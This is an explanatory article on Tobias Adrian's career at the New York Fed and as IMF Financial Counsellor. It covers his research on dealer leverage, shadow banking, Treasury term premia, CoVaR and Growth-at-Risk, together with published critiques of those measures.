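# Tobias Adrian's career: from the New York Fed to IMF Financial Counsellor

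## Who is Tobias Adrian, and what did Adrian do at the New York Fed?

Tobias Adrian (born 1971) is a German and American economist who studies financial markets and the risks they pose to the wider economy. He worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York from August 2003 until the end of 2016. From January 2017 to 31 August 2026 he was Financial Counsellor of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and directed its Monetary and Capital Markets Department.

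Much of his work concerns systemic risk, which is the risk that trouble at some institutions or markets impairs the whole financial system and harms the economy. When one firm fails, its owners and lenders lose money. The failure becomes systemic when it pushes other firms to dump assets or stop lending, and people who never dealt with the first firm can no longer borrow.

Leverage, which is total assets divided by equity (the owners' own money), makes such chains more likely. A firm with $100 of assets and $5 of equity has borrowed the other $95. Its leverage is 20, and a 5 percent fall in the value of its assets wipes out that equity. Nonbanks also matter here. These are financial firms such as hedge funds, asset managers and broker-dealers (firms that trade securities for clients and for themselves). Some of them borrow for days and invest for years, much as banks do, but they have no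 insured deposits and, before 2008, had no central bank to borrow from in a panic.

The New York Fed is one of twelve regional banks that, with a Board of Governors in Washington, make up the US central bank. It helps make and carry out monetary policy, operates payment systems and supervises financial firms, according to a recruitment guide from the New York Fed (2015). Its economists do both independent research and analysis that supports policy, according to the New York Fed's *Staff Economists* page. Their published papers carry a notice that the views are the authors' own. Adrian's papers are therefore not statements of Fed policy, and advice he gave inside the Bank may never have been published.

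### Education and thesis

According to the CV on his website, Adrian received a Diplom from Goethe University Frankfurt and a Maîtrise in applied economics, a fourth-year degree, from Dauphine University in Paris in 1995. He had already earned a DEUG, a French diploma for the first two years of university, at Dauphine in 1993 and a Licence there in 1994. Some biographies give the DEUG as his Dauphine degree, while the IMF's *Tobias Adrian* (2025) gives the Maîtrise. After a year as an analyst at the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank in Brussels, he earned an MSc in econometrics and mathematical economics from the London School of Economics in 1998 and a PhD in economics from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2003.

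Adrian's (2003) thesis, *Learning, dynamics of beliefs, and asset pricing*, consists of three essays. MIT's catalogue lists Olivier Blanchard, Xavier Gabaix and Stephen Ross as his advisers. Some biographies leave out Gabaix.

Its first essay is about arbitrageurs who trade on statistical patterns and must learn from prices and trading volume how a stock behaves in the long run. Because a price rise also carries information, their best strategy can be to buy more as the price goes up. Prices then respond unevenly to news, and in some ranges a small piece of news can have a large effect.

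The second essay, with Francesco Franzoni, applies learning to a well-known puzzle. In the capital asset pricing model, a stock's expected return depends on its beta, a measure of how strongly it moves with the market. Yet "value" stocks, which are cheap relative to the company's book value, have earned more than their betas seem to justify. Adrian and Franzoni argue that investors remember when value stocks were riskier, so they expect higher betas than recent data show and demand higher returns. With betas adjusted for those expectations, the model can explain the average returns on ten portfolios of stocks sorted by book value relative to price.

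In the third essay Adrian, who later became known for measuring spillovers between firms, tested whether financial contagion spread the Great Depression. Contagion here means that a shock specific to one country moves asset prices in another in ways that the second country's fundamentals do not justify. He looked at the 1929 stock market crash and the Latin American debt crises of 1931, and rejected contagion in both, except for the French stock market.

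### The posts at the New York Fed

Adrian's CV gives this sequence of ranks:

| Years | Rank |
|---|---|
| 2003–06 | Economist |
| 2006–08 | Senior Economist |
| 2008–09 | Research Officer |
| 2009–10 | Assistant Vice President |
| 2010–13 | Vice President |
| 2013–16 | Senior Vice President |

Adrian joined the New York Fed in August 2003, became an officer in June 2008, an assistant vice president in January 2009 and a vice president in June 2010, according to a New York Fed press release (2010). His officer posts were all in the capital markets function of the Research and Statistics Group. Another New York Fed release, *Assessing the Shadow Banking System* (2013), still listed him as a vice president in July 2013, which suggests that his last promotion came in the second half of that year.

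His CV also lists two management roles, Head of Capital Markets Research from 2012 to 2015 and Associate Director of Research in 2015 and 2016. Fed pages confirm the second title. For the first, they confirm only that he worked in the capital markets function, not that he led it.

The fullest account of his work in these posts is his 2016 exit interview, *Hey, Economist! Tobias Adrian Reflects on His Work at the N.Y. Fed*, on the Bank's research blog, Liberty Street Economics. He began to focus on systemic risk in 2005, when he briefed colleagues on how to measure it among hedge funds. Timothy Geithner, then the Bank's president, kept asking about it, and the near-failure of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in 1998 was still a fresh memory. Adrian's papers on leverage with Hyun Song Shin and on systemic risk with Markus Brunnermeier, both then at Princeton, came out of this period.

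In the same interview, Adrian says that during the 2008 crisis he worked under William Dudley on the distress of financial institutions. He says he helped to assess particular firms and to develop two emergency lending programmes, the Primary Dealer Credit Facility and the Commercial Paper Funding Facility. The evidence for this role is mostly his own account, though his official IMF biography also says that he contributed to crisis management. Neither source credits him with any particular feature of either programme.

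### Emergency lending to securities dealers

*The Federal Reserve's Primary Dealer Credit Facility* (Adrian, Burke and McAndrews, 2009) studies the first of those programmes. Primary dealers are the banks and broker-dealers that trade government securities with the New York Fed. They finance much of what they hold through repurchase agreements, or repos, in which the dealer sells a security and promises to buy it back at a fixed price on a set date, often the next day. A repo is in effect a loan with the security as collateral. At the end of 2007, repos made up 38 percent of broker-dealers' liabilities, compared with less than 10 percent at commercial banks.

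The lender protects itself with a haircut, the gap between what the collateral is worth and what the dealer can borrow against it. At a haircut of 3 percent, the dealer can borrow $97 against $100 of securities. The haircut also caps leverage. A dealer who funds everything this way needs $3 of its own money for each $100 of securities, so its leverage is about 33. If the haircut doubles to 6 percent, the same $3 supports only $50 of securities, and the dealer must find another $3 or sell half of what it owns.

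In the two weeks before 16 March 2008, haircuts on some mortgage securities doubled. Bear Stearns, a large investment bank, could not replace its funding and came within a day of bankruptcy. Adrian and colleagues describe the spiral the Fed feared next, in which dealers sell, prices drop, lenders see riskier collateral and raise haircuts again, and dealers sell more. The market was more fragile than in 1998 because the overnight share of dealers' repo funding had risen from around half to 75 percent, which let lenders tighten terms every morning, and because dealers were pledging assets that would take longer to sell.

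The facility, which the Fed created on 16 March, let dealers borrow overnight from the Fed against a fairly wide range of collateral. The Fed charged its discount rate, normally above the repo rate, and added a rising fee for dealers who borrowed on more than 45 business days. Dealers therefore had little reason to use the facility in calm markets.

In September the danger moved to the plumbing. Most repos ran through one of two clearing banks, which each morning returned the cash to the lender and the securities to the borrower, and carried the risk themselves until evening. With Lehman Brothers close to bankruptcy, a clearing bank might have refused to do this one morning. Money market funds and pension funds would then have held piles of securities that they had to sell fast. On 14 September the Fed began to accept every kind of collateral then in use in this market, shares and low-rated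 bonds included. (A later post by Adrian gives 12 September, but the 2009 study cites the Fed's announcement of the 14th.)

Borrowing rose from zero the week before to $59.7 billion on 17 September. *The Fed's Emergency Liquidity Facilities during the Financial Crisis* (Adrian and Schaumburg, 2012) puts the peak at $155.8 billion on 29 September, more than all commercial banks together were borrowing at the Fed's discount window. Eighteen of the twenty primary dealers used the facility at some point. It made no losses and earned an estimated $292 million in fees and surcharges.

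The 2009 study's main evidence that the programme worked is that the cost of insuring against a dealer's default fell for about three months after the launch. That is weak evidence, because the rescue of Bear Stearns took place in the same days and could have had the same effect. Adrian and Schaumburg add that borrowing dropped quickly after the peak. Dealers would be expected to stop using a last resort once markets recovered, but markets could have recovered for reasons other than the programme. The absence of losses also does not prove that the Fed charged enough for the risk. Adrian was also assessing a programme that he had helped to develop.

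Adrian and colleagues address the objection that the facility creates moral hazard, since dealers who know the Fed will lend to them may take more risk and put off raising equity. They reply that the facility also shielded prudent firms from the damage done by reckless ones. They concede that the objection has force, and suggest that the risk would be smaller if the Fed lent only to dealers it supervised. When the Fed revived the facility in the pandemic, it offered loans of up to ninety days (Liberty Street Economics, 2020).

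### Mapping the shadow banking system

Adrian's crisis work also led to a map of the shadow banking system, of which dealers were one part. Pozsar, Adrian, Adam Ashcraft and Hayley Boesky published the accompanying paper in July 2010 and a revised version, *Shadow Banking*, in 2013. By their definition, shadow banks do three things that banks do, but without direct and explicit access to central bank lending or public guarantees. They fund long-term loans with short-term debt, fund assets that are hard to sell with claims that are easy to sell, and turn risky loans into debt that looks safer.

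A bank makes a loan, holds it and funds it with deposits, all under one roof. The paper breaks the same job into a chain of seven basic steps (some chains skip a few, and others add more), each with its own kind of firm, and matches each step with the emergency programmes that propped it up in the crisis:

| Step | Who does what | Emergency support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finance companies make loans | Commercial Paper Funding Facility |
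| 2 | Conduits (companies set up to hold loans) store them | Commercial Paper Funding Facility |
| 3 | Broker-dealers pool loans into asset-backed securities | Term Asset-Backed Securities Loan Facility |
| 4 | Trading desks and conduits hold those securities | Term Securities Lending Facility; a special vehicle for Bear Stearns's assets |
| 5 | Broker-dealers repackage the securities into new ones | A special vehicle for securities that the insurer AIG had guaranteed |
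| 6 | Investment vehicles and credit hedge funds hold the results | Term Auction Facility; currency swaps with other central banks |
| 7 | Money market funds and other cash investors fund the chain | Primary Dealer Credit Facility; two facilities for money market investors |

Worse loans went through a longer chain. Car loans and credit card debt usually took three steps, while subprime mortgages took seven or more. At the end of the chain, a saver held a money market fund share that seemed as safe as a deposit.

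Shadow banking seemed safe because banks provided credit lines and insurers provided guarantees. Pozsar and colleagues argue that nearly everyone involved underestimated how closely the prices of different assets would move together in a crisis. The guarantors therefore held too little capital and sold their protection too cheaply. From the summer of 2007, investors who doubted the guarantors began withdrawing their money, and the run ended only when public support had replaced the private credit lines and guarantees.

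The paper's best-known figure is its estimate that shadow bank liabilities reached nearly $22 trillion in June 2007, against around $14 trillion at traditional banks. This figure counts the same credit more than once as it passes down the chain, so the authors warn against reading it as the amount of credit that shadow banks supplied, and also plot a smaller net measure. They call the study primarily descriptive, which is fair. They say that official support reduced the damage to the economy, but do not estimate what would have happened without it. They predicted that stricter capital and liquidity rules for banks and insurers would make shadow banking more profitable, and so keep it large.

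After the crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave the Fed a mandate to monitor the whole financial sector, and Adrian helped develop a framework for doing so. The framework distinguishes shocks, which start financial trouble, from vulnerabilities, which amplify it. In 2013, while on secondment to the US Treasury, he was lead author of the annual report of the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings US financial regulators together. The report described unusually low compensation for risk in bond markets, which sold off sharply later that year.

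### Splitting the bond yield

To say that compensation for risk is low, one has to measure it, and nobody can observe it directly. The interest rate on a ten-year US government bond has two parts:

*ten-year yield = average short-term rate that investors expect over the ten years + term premium*

The term premium is the extra yield investors want for bearing the risk that short-term rates turn out differently than they expect. If a bond yields 4 percent and investors expect short-term rates to average 3 percent over its life, the premium is 1 percentage point. Central banks care about the distinction because a rise in yields may mean that investors expect tighter policy, or only that they want a higher premium for the same risk.

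Adrian, Crump and Moench (2013), in *Pricing the term structure with linear regressions*, showed how to split bond yields into expected short-term rates and a term premium using three rounds of ordinary regression, which computers can do quickly. The model starts from five factors, the common movements behind yields of all maturities. The first regression separates the predictable part of each factor from the surprises. The second measures how strongly bond returns react to those surprises, and the third estimates the reward investors demand for each kind of exposure. Setting that reward to zero gives the yield that expected short-term rates alone would produce, and the rest of the yield is the term premium. The model also rules out arbitrage, meaning riskless profit from trading bonds of different maturities against one another.

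The estimates depend on the method, however. In *Treasury Term Premia*, Adrian, Crump and colleagues (2014) published daily estimates back to June 1961 and compared them with two alternatives, one based on surveys of forecasters and one from an older Fed model by Kim and Wright that uses some survey data. Since the financial crisis, the new estimate had been considerably higher than both, which implied that short-term rates would stay lower than forecasters expected. A simple average of the new estimate and the survey-based one was very close to Kim and Wright's, which suggests that the surveys explain most of the gap. A Federal Reserve note (2017) also found that the two models can differ materially at times.

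Others used the model anyway. By March 2017, Bloomberg and the *Financial Times* had both published stories based on its estimates, former Fed chairman Ben Bernanke had charted the term premium's decline on his blog, and one reporter had called the model "increasingly canonical", according to Liberty Street Economics. New York Fed economists used it to argue that the 2013 sell-off came almost entirely from a higher term premium, with little change in the expected path of short-term rates. In August 2026, the New York Fed's Applied Macroeconomics & Econometrics Center still listed Treasury term premia among its data products, almost ten years after Adrian left for the IMF.

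## What did the research on leverage and systemic risk show?

Adrian's best-known work with Hyun Song Shin is about what financial firms do when their assets gain value. In *Liquidity and Leverage*, Adrian and Shin (2008) found that securities dealers borrow more and buy more, while a passive investor would let leverage fall. They had a first draft in June 2007, just before the financial crisis broke out, and published the final article in the *Journal of Financial Intermediation* (Adrian and Shin, 2010). By then, none of the five Wall Street investment banks in their data was still an independent dealer.

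### Leverage that rises in booms

A family with a house worth 100 and a mortgage of 90 has equity of 10 and leverage of 10. If the house's value rises to 110 and the family does nothing, its equity rises to 20 and its leverage falls to 5.5.

In US data for 1963 to 2006, this pattern is clear for households and weaker for non-financial companies. Commercial banks' leverage often stayed the same as their assets grew, as if they were targeting a fixed ratio. Broker-dealers' leverage rose and fell with their assets. Adrian and Shin call this procyclical leverage. It rises in booms and falls in busts, which amplifies both.

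Even a firm that only holds its leverage steady at 10 has to trade in a destabilising way:

| Step | Assets | Equity | Debt | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Prices rise 1 percent | 101 | 11 | 90 | 9.2 |
| The firm borrows 9 and buys securities | 110 | 11 | 99 | 10 |
| The securities lose 1 in value | 109 | 10 | 99 | 10.9 |
| The firm sells 9 and repays debt | 100 | 10 | 90 | 10 |

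If a firm keeps its assets at 10 times its equity, a gain of 1 leads it to buy 9 more in assets, and a loss of 1 leads it to sell 9. It therefore buys after prices rise and sells after they fall. If its trades are large enough to move the market, its purchases push prices up further, its equity grows again and it buys more. When prices fall, forced sales can lower them further and lead to more sales, as the Fed feared in March 2008. A firm with procyclical leverage trades even more, because it also raises its target leverage in good times and cuts it in bad ones.

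Adrian and Shin used the quarterly filings of Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley up to early 2008. When a bank's assets grew 1 percentage point faster, its leverage grew about 0.83 percentage points faster. Part of that is arithmetic, since leverage growth is asset growth minus equity growth, so the two must move together when equity is constant. The main finding is that equity hardly changed and the banks paid for growth with debt, much of it in repos.

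To test whether this borrowing affected prices, Adrian and Shin compared weekly repo data from the Fed's primary dealers for 1990 to 2008 with the VIX, an index of the stock market volatility implied by option prices. Faster repo growth in one week predicted a fall in the VIX the next. Adding repo growth to the forecast raised the share of VIX changes it explained from 4.9 to 9 percent. The gap between implied and actual volatility, which is roughly the price investors pay for protection, narrowed, while actual volatility did not respond. That fits the idea that dealers with room to borrow bid down the price of risk, but the effect is small, and dealers may also borrow more because they expect calmer markets.

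### Value-at-Risk as a limit on borrowing

Dealers make booms and busts worse unintentionally, and Adrian and Shin trace this behaviour to Value-at-Risk (VaR), a standard risk-management tool. VaR is the loss that a portfolio or firm should exceed only with a stated small probability, such as 1 percent. If a bank's daily VaR at that level is $50 million, it should lose more than $50 million on about one day in a hundred.

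Adrian and Shin (2014), in *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk*, examined the rule that a bank's equity must cover its VaR. Write *v* for VaR per dollar of assets. Then:

*equity = v × assets, so leverage = assets / equity = 1 / v*

If *v* is 4 percent, leverage is 25. If *v* rises to 8 percent, leverage must fall to 12.5, so the bank has to sell half its assets or double its equity, like a dealer whose haircut doubles. The rise in measured risk forces this even if the bank has lost no money. Market turmoil raises measured risk at many banks at once, so many of them have to sell together.

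Those percentages are illustrative. The five investment banks' disclosed trading VaR averaged $49 million, while their equity averaged about $13 billion. The 2014 study therefore tests whether VaR stays in proportion to equity, not whether the two are equal.

The rule that banks keep VaR proportional to equity held up well in the crisis for the five investment banks and three large commercial banks. VaR per dollar of assets climbed more than five standard deviations above its pre-crisis average. Leverage fell by more than five standard deviations between the second and fourth quarters of 2008, and the ratio of VaR to equity barely changed. The rule predicts that leverage falls 1 percent when VaR per dollar of assets rises 1 percent, but regressions over a longer period for the five investment banks show a fall of only 0.38 to 0.48 percent. The relationship came close to one for one only from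 late 2007 to 2009, so the rule describes banks better under stress than in ordinary times.

Banks estimate VaR from past data, so it lags changes in risk. The volatility implied by options on the banks' own shares peaked in December 2008, six months before their VaR per dollar of assets did. After a long calm, VaR is low and the rule lets a bank borrow heavily, whatever risks have built up. Regulation reinforced this practice. According to Liberty Street Economics, the major US investment banks adopted the Basel II capital framework, which includes VaR constraints, in 2004.

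Lenders might insist on such a rule even without regulators. In Adrian and Shin's model, a bank borrows against its assets and can choose good securities or bad ones, which return less on average but have a wider spread of outcomes. Shareholders keep the gains if a gamble pays off, while lenders bear much of the loss if it fails, so the temptation to gamble grows with debt. Lenders therefore cap the loan at the largest amount at which the bank still prefers the good securities. When outcomes follow distributions from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare events, this cap keeps the bank's probability of default the same in booms and busts, as the VaR rule does. To keep that probability constant, leverage has to fall when prospects worsen.

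They offer this as one possible explanation and do not claim the rule is good for the economy. The rule can solve a problem between a bank and its lender, but the resulting sales can hurt everyone else.

The finding depends on how equity is measured. Adrian and Shin show that if the stock market value of a bank's shares is used instead of book equity (assets minus debts in the accounts), leverage rises in a downturn, because share prices collapse while debt does not. They argue that total assets measure how much a bank lends, which is their question, while market value measures what the bank is worth. In later work, Adrian, Boyarchenko and Shin found that banks and dealers keep book equity smooth by adjusting payouts to shareholders, and that market leverage largely follows valuations. This supports using book leverage to study lending decisions. Market leverage is still the figure to use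 for judging how close investors think a bank is to failure.

### From VaR to CoVaR

Value at risk (VaR) measures each bank's risk in isolation, so a regulator who relies on it cannot see how much one bank's trouble coincides with trouble elsewhere. In *CoVaR*, Adrian and Brunnermeier proposed a measure of risk across the financial system. The New York Fed issued the first version as a staff report on 5 September 2008, ten days before Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, and the *American Economic Review* published the article in 2016.

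Adrian and Brunnermeier (2011) explain the idea in a blog post with the same title. In their example, two banks report the same VaR, so they are equally risky by that measure. But the risk of the financial system is no higher than usual when bank A is in distress, and much higher when bank B is. Bank B may also earn more if investors pay for systemic risk, and competition may then push bank A to copy it.

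CoVaR is the Value-at-Risk of the financial system given that a particular institution is in a stated condition, such as distress. Let *X(i)* be firm *i*'s loss in a week, as a percentage of the market value of its equity, and *X(system)* the same for all financial firms together. At the 99 percent level, the definitions are:

*Pr[ X(i) ≤ VaR(i) ] = 99%*

*Pr[ X(system) ≤ CoVaR(i), given that X(i) = VaR(i) ] = 99%*

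*Delta-CoVaR(i) = CoVaR when X(i) = VaR(i), minus CoVaR when X(i) is at its median*

The system carries some risk even when firm *i* is having a normal week, so Delta-CoVaR subtracts that risk to isolate the extra risk that goes with the firm's distress. Defining distress by the firm's own VaR makes it equally likely for every firm. If distress meant a fixed loss of, say, 20 percent, a cautious firm could score worse merely because such a loss is more extreme for it.

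To estimate CoVaR, Adrian and Brunnermeier mainly use quantile regression. (Adrian later used the same technique for Growth-at-Risk, which estimates how bad GDP growth could be.) An ordinary regression of the system's losses on a firm's losses draws a line through the average outcome. A quantile regression at the 99 percent level draws a line with about 99 percent of the weeks below it. The computer finds this line by penalising a miss above it 99 times as heavily as an equal miss below. The height of the line at any given loss of the firm is the system's CoVaR:

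*CoVaR = a + b × X(i), so Delta-CoVaR = b × (distress loss − median loss)*

For example, if the slope *b* is 0.3, the firm's distress loss is 10 percent and its median loss is zero, Delta-CoVaR is 0.3 × 10, or 3 percentage points. If the system's VaR is 5 percent when the firm is in its median state, it is 8 percent when the firm is in distress. In the full version, the estimates also vary weekly with seven market indicators, such as credit spreads and stock market volatility.

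Small firms can have a high Delta-CoVaR if they behave alike. No single savings and loan association was large enough to threaten the US financial system in the late 1980s, but as a group they were dangerous. Adrian and Brunnermeier describe such firms as "systemic as part of a herd". If one big bank split into identical clones, each clone would have the same percentage Delta-CoVaR as the original.

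### What the estimates showed

The 2016 article covers 1,823 listed US banks, broker-dealers, insurers and real estate companies, with weekly data from 1971 to mid-2013. The average firm had a weekly VaR of 11.1 percent and a Delta-CoVaR of about 1.2 percentage points. The two measures were only very loosely related across firms but strongly related over time, since both rise in turbulent periods. So VaR is a fair guide to when risk is high, but a poor guide to which firms' distress coincides with trouble in the financial system.

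Delta-CoVaR has the same weakness as VaR. It is low in calm years, when firms are taking on the risks that hurt them later. Adrian and Brunnermeier therefore built a forward-looking version, which predicts a firm's future Delta-CoVaR from market conditions and the firm's current characteristics. High leverage, large size, heavy reliance on short-term debt, and a long run of high share valuations predicted a higher Delta-CoVaR up to two years ahead. During the credit boom of 2003 to 2006, the forward measure was relatively high while the current one was low.

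They then tested how well it would have predicted differences among several hundred bank holding companies in the crisis, and ran the same test with forecasts of VaR:

| Data up to | Forecast horizon | Variation in crisis Delta-CoVaR explained by forward Delta-CoVaR | Same, by forward VaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2006 | Two years | 36.6% | 1.0% |
| End of 2007 | One year | 17.8% | 0.0% |
| Third quarter of 2008 | One quarter | 78.9% | 0.0% |

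The first row is the impressive one because it uses only data from before the crisis. The last is less useful because the crisis was well under way by the third quarter of 2008. Oddly, the one-year forecast did worse than the two-year forecast. The forecasts cover which banks would have a high Delta-CoVaR once a crisis came, not whether or when one would come. The test compares them with later estimates of Delta-CoVaR, not with bank failures or lost output.

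### Objections to CoVaR

Adrian and Brunnermeier acknowledge that Delta-CoVaR measures association, not cause. If two banks hold the same mortgage securities and fall together, both can have a high Delta-CoVaR although neither has harmed the other. The measure can also understate the danger of a spillover, because firms that see one coming may protect themselves. Someone monitoring the whole system can tolerate not knowing the cause, since banks that fall together are dangerous whether or not they harm one another, but it is a bigger problem for a regulator who wants to charge one bank for the damage it does.

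Data are also scarce, because extreme losses are rare by definition. The worst 1 percent of the weeks between 1971 and 2013 comes to just 22 weeks. In *Model Risk of Systemic Risk Models*, Danielsson, James and colleagues (2011) called the signal from CoVaR and a rival measure, marginal expected shortfall (a firm's average loss on the market's worst days), "highly unreliable".

Danielsson, James and colleagues (2015), in *Can We Prove a Bank Guilty of Creating Systemic Risk?*, tested how reliably marginal expected shortfall and CoVaR identify risky banks. They assumed that the models were correct and that the only errors came from limited data, which favored both measures. Using daily returns on the 200 largest US financial firms from 1974 to 2012, in five-year windows, they found that a regulator could identify, beyond reasonable doubt, 39 percent of the truly risky banks with marginal expected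 shortfall and 6 percent with CoVaR. Other window lengths and sample sizes made no material difference.

To judge whether that is good enough, they compared two policies: high capital requirements only for the banks that the measure picks out, or high requirements for every bank. They took the expected cost of crises to be 2.64 percent of output a year, the cost of high capital at all banks to be 0.72 percent, and one bank in ten to be risky. Targeting is then the cheaper policy only if the measure catches at least this share of the risky banks:

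*(2.64 − 0.72) / (2.64 − 0.1 × 0.72) ≈ 75%*

The inputs are debatable, since "beyond reasonable doubt" is a demanding standard for a regulator and economists disagree about how much bank capital costs society. But even if capital costs 50 percent more than assumed, the threshold drops only to 62 percent, and CoVaR is still far from meeting it.

Adrian and Brunnermeier accept that such estimates are imprecise. They proposed the forward version partly because size and leverage are much easier to measure than extreme losses. They also re-estimated Delta-CoVaR for a portfolio of two firms with data going back to 1926, and found a 96 percent correlation with the estimates that start in 1971. This check covers only two firms, however, and does not show that the ranking of banks is reliable. In another check, their estimates of firms' own VaR at the 99 percent level, which feed into Delta-CoVaR,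 passed a standard accuracy test for only 46 percent of firms.

Some of the statistical difficulty comes from CoVaR's original definition, which requires a loss exactly equal to VaR. Strictly speaking, such a loss has zero probability. *Nonparametric Inference for Extreme CoVaR and CoES* (2025) notes that this complicates inference, though it discusses the reverse case, a firm's risk given distress in the system. Later researchers changed the condition to a loss at or beyond VaR. According to *CoVaR under Asymptotic Independence* (2026), this change includes more severe distress and lets researchers check the estimates against actual losses with standard methods. The paper still counts CoVaR among the popular measures of systemic risk.

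Better data would not remove the objection of Löffler and Raupach (2015), in *Pitfalls in the use of systemic risk measures*, who show that a bank can improve its score by becoming riskier. If returns follow a normal distribution, Delta-CoVaR at the 99 percent level is:

*Delta-CoVaR = 2.33 × (covariance of the bank with the system) / (volatility of the bank)*

Suppose a small bank makes a large bet on something unrelated to the rest of the market, and its volatility doubles. Its covariance with the system hardly changes, so its Delta-CoVaR falls by about half. The bank looks safer by this measure, even though it is more likely to fail and the system is, if anything, slightly riskier. Löffler and Raupach find the same effect in simulations with more frequent extreme losses. They also find that Delta-CoVaR tends to be low for "infectious" banks, whose losses spread to others, and that a bank's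 choices can raise its competitors' scores by more than its own.

Adrian and Brunnermeier partly answer this in their article with the example of a venture capital firm whose returns are mostly noise. A crisis would hurt the firm, but its own distress is little evidence of trouble elsewhere, so a low Delta-CoVaR is correct. The lower score for Löffler and Raupach's bank is also correct as a description. It does harm only when a regulator bases a charge on it and the bank starts to manage the score.

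Adrian and Brunnermeier became more cautious about that use. In 2011 they wrote that regulatory requirements on the bank with the high Delta-CoVaR would stop competitors from drifting towards the same strategy. In the 2016 article they still recommended the forward version for monitoring and as possible guidance for policy, but said regulators should not make Delta-CoVaR an explicit target or use it to set taxes on systemic risk.

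## What did Adrian do as IMF Financial Counsellor?

Adrian left the New York Fed at the end of 2016 to run the IMF's work on finance. The IMF monitors the economies of its 191 member countries, lends to governments that run short of foreign currency, and advises central banks and finance ministries. Adrian's job carried two titles, Financial Counsellor and director of the Monetary and Capital Markets Department (MCM). According to the IMF, he led its work on financial stability, monetary policy, regulation, failing banks, capital markets and digital money. He also oversaw practical help to member countries, for example with supervising banks or managing public debt.

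Adrian was responsible for the Global Financial Stability Report (GFSR), which covers dangers in financial markets that could upset the IMF's forecasts for growth and inflation. Those forecasts appear in the *World Economic Outlook*, which the IMF's chief economist presents. The chief economist holds a separate post, Economic Counsellor, and runs the Research Department. Adrian stayed for nine years and eight months, longer than recent chief economists, who have stayed between three and seven years according to Bloomberg Law's *IMF Top Economist Gourinchas to Step Down to Return to Academia* (2026).

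Christine Lagarde, then the IMF's Managing Director, announced Adrian's appointment on 28 November 2016. He succeeded José Viñals, who had announced his departure in July, and started on 3 January 2017. In the IMF's press release (2016), Lagarde attributed the choice to his experience with capital markets, his policy work at the New York Fed and his published research.

IMF staff have published the *Global Financial Stability Report* (GFSR) since March 2002, and now do so every spring and autumn. The Executive Directors, who represent the member countries, discuss each issue and suggest changes, but the views in it are those of the staff. The last issue under Adrian, the April GFSR (IMF, 2026), dealt with the war in the Middle East and with nonbanks that invest in emerging markets. It has a long section on how market turmoil can grow into wider instability, an idea close to the distinction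 between shocks and vulnerabilities that Adrian had used at the Fed.

### Growth-at-Risk

Growth-at-Risk estimates how low GDP growth could fall at a stated low probability, given current financial conditions. It applies Value-at-Risk to a whole economy. If Growth-at-Risk at the 5 percent level is −1 percent, there is a 5 percent chance that growth will be −1 percent or lower. Most economic forecasts instead give a single number, such as growth of 2 percent next year.

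Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone set out the method in *Vulnerable Growth* (2019). They issued a first version in September 2016, while Adrian was still at the New York Fed. They used US GDP growth from 1973 to 2015 and the Chicago Fed's National Financial Conditions Index, which combines 105 measures of risk, credit and leverage. The index rises when conditions tighten, for example when lenders charge risky borrowers more or markets become volatile.

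The first step is quantile regression, the technique behind CoVaR. For each chosen percentile of growth, the computer estimates a separate line:

*growth at that percentile = a + b × financial conditions + c × current growth*

Adrian and his co-authors found that *b* is much more negative for the 5th percentile than for the median or the 95th, which means that financial conditions do not affect all outcomes equally. In the second step, they fit a smooth curve through the estimated percentiles to get a probability for every possible growth rate. The curve can lean to one side and give extreme outcomes more weight than a normal bell curve.

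The result is that when financial conditions tighten, average growth falls and the range of likely outcomes widens. On the downside these two changes add up, and on the upside they roughly cancel out. Here is an example with invented numbers and an ordinary bell curve:

| | Normal conditions | Tight conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Standard deviation | 1.5 points | 2.7 points |
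| 5th percentile | 0.5% | −3.4% |
| 95th percentile | 5.5% | 5.4% |

The average outcome has worsened by 2 points, but the bad outcome has worsened by almost 4 points and the good one has hardly changed. A forecaster who looked only at the average would miss this difference.

Most of this evidence comes from a few episodes. Liberty Street Economics' *Vulnerable Growth* (2018) explains that growth and financial conditions are largely uncorrelated in normal times, and that the negative relationship comes mainly from quarters with extremely tight conditions. In that post, Adrian and his co-authors also report that forecasts made without later data were very similar to the full-sample estimates. But the data end in 2015, so they leave out the collapse and rebound of 2020, as Chernis, Coe and Vahey (2022) point out.

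At the IMF, Adrian extended the method to other countries and longer horizons. *The Term Structure of Growth-at-Risk* (Adrian, Grinberg and colleagues, 2018) studied 11 advanced economies and again found that the 5th percentile of growth responds more to financial conditions than the median or the upper percentiles do. It also found that loose conditions make a very bad outcome less likely in the next few quarters but more likely a few years later, especially during a credit boom. VaR and Delta-CoVaR have the same problem, since they are low while risks build up, but here the longer horizon makes it visible.

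The IMF soon used the method in its *Global Financial Stability Report*. The October 2017 edition, published in Adrian's first autumn in the post, was titled *Is Growth at Risk?* and included a chapter on financial conditions and Growth-at-Risk. IMF economists later applied the method in their assessments of individual countries, and other policy institutions adopted it too. Adrian directed the department that writes the report, so the report's use of the method is not an independent endorsement.

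### Does it give early warning?

The main objection to Growth-at-Risk is that financial conditions may only reflect what is already happening in the economy. In *When Is Growth at Risk?* (2020), Plagborg-Møller, Reichlin and colleagues noted that the Chicago Fed index moves closely with output and employment. If credit tightens because a recession has begun, the index will appear to predict low growth, but a forecaster could have learned the same from other data.

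They therefore split the information into two factors. The "global factor" captures the common movement in a large set of economic and financial data, and the "financial factor" captures what the financial data still share after the global factor is removed. They then used Adrian's method to forecast US growth one quarter and one year ahead from 1984 to 2019, adding data one quarter at a time.

The financial factor hardly improved the forecasts. No version predicted the 2008 recession, and the range of forecast outcomes widened only after credit spreads had jumped in late 2008. The data were somewhat informative about average growth, but estimates of how the range and lopsidedness of outcomes change over time were very imprecise, in the United States and in twelve other countries. If only the average is predictable, the 5th percentile moves up and down with it, and Growth-at-Risk adds little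 to an ordinary forecast.

The pandemic was a partial exception. By 1 April 2020, financial data had lowered the forecasts, while the other data still covered the months before the lockdown. But no model came close to predicting the size of the slump.

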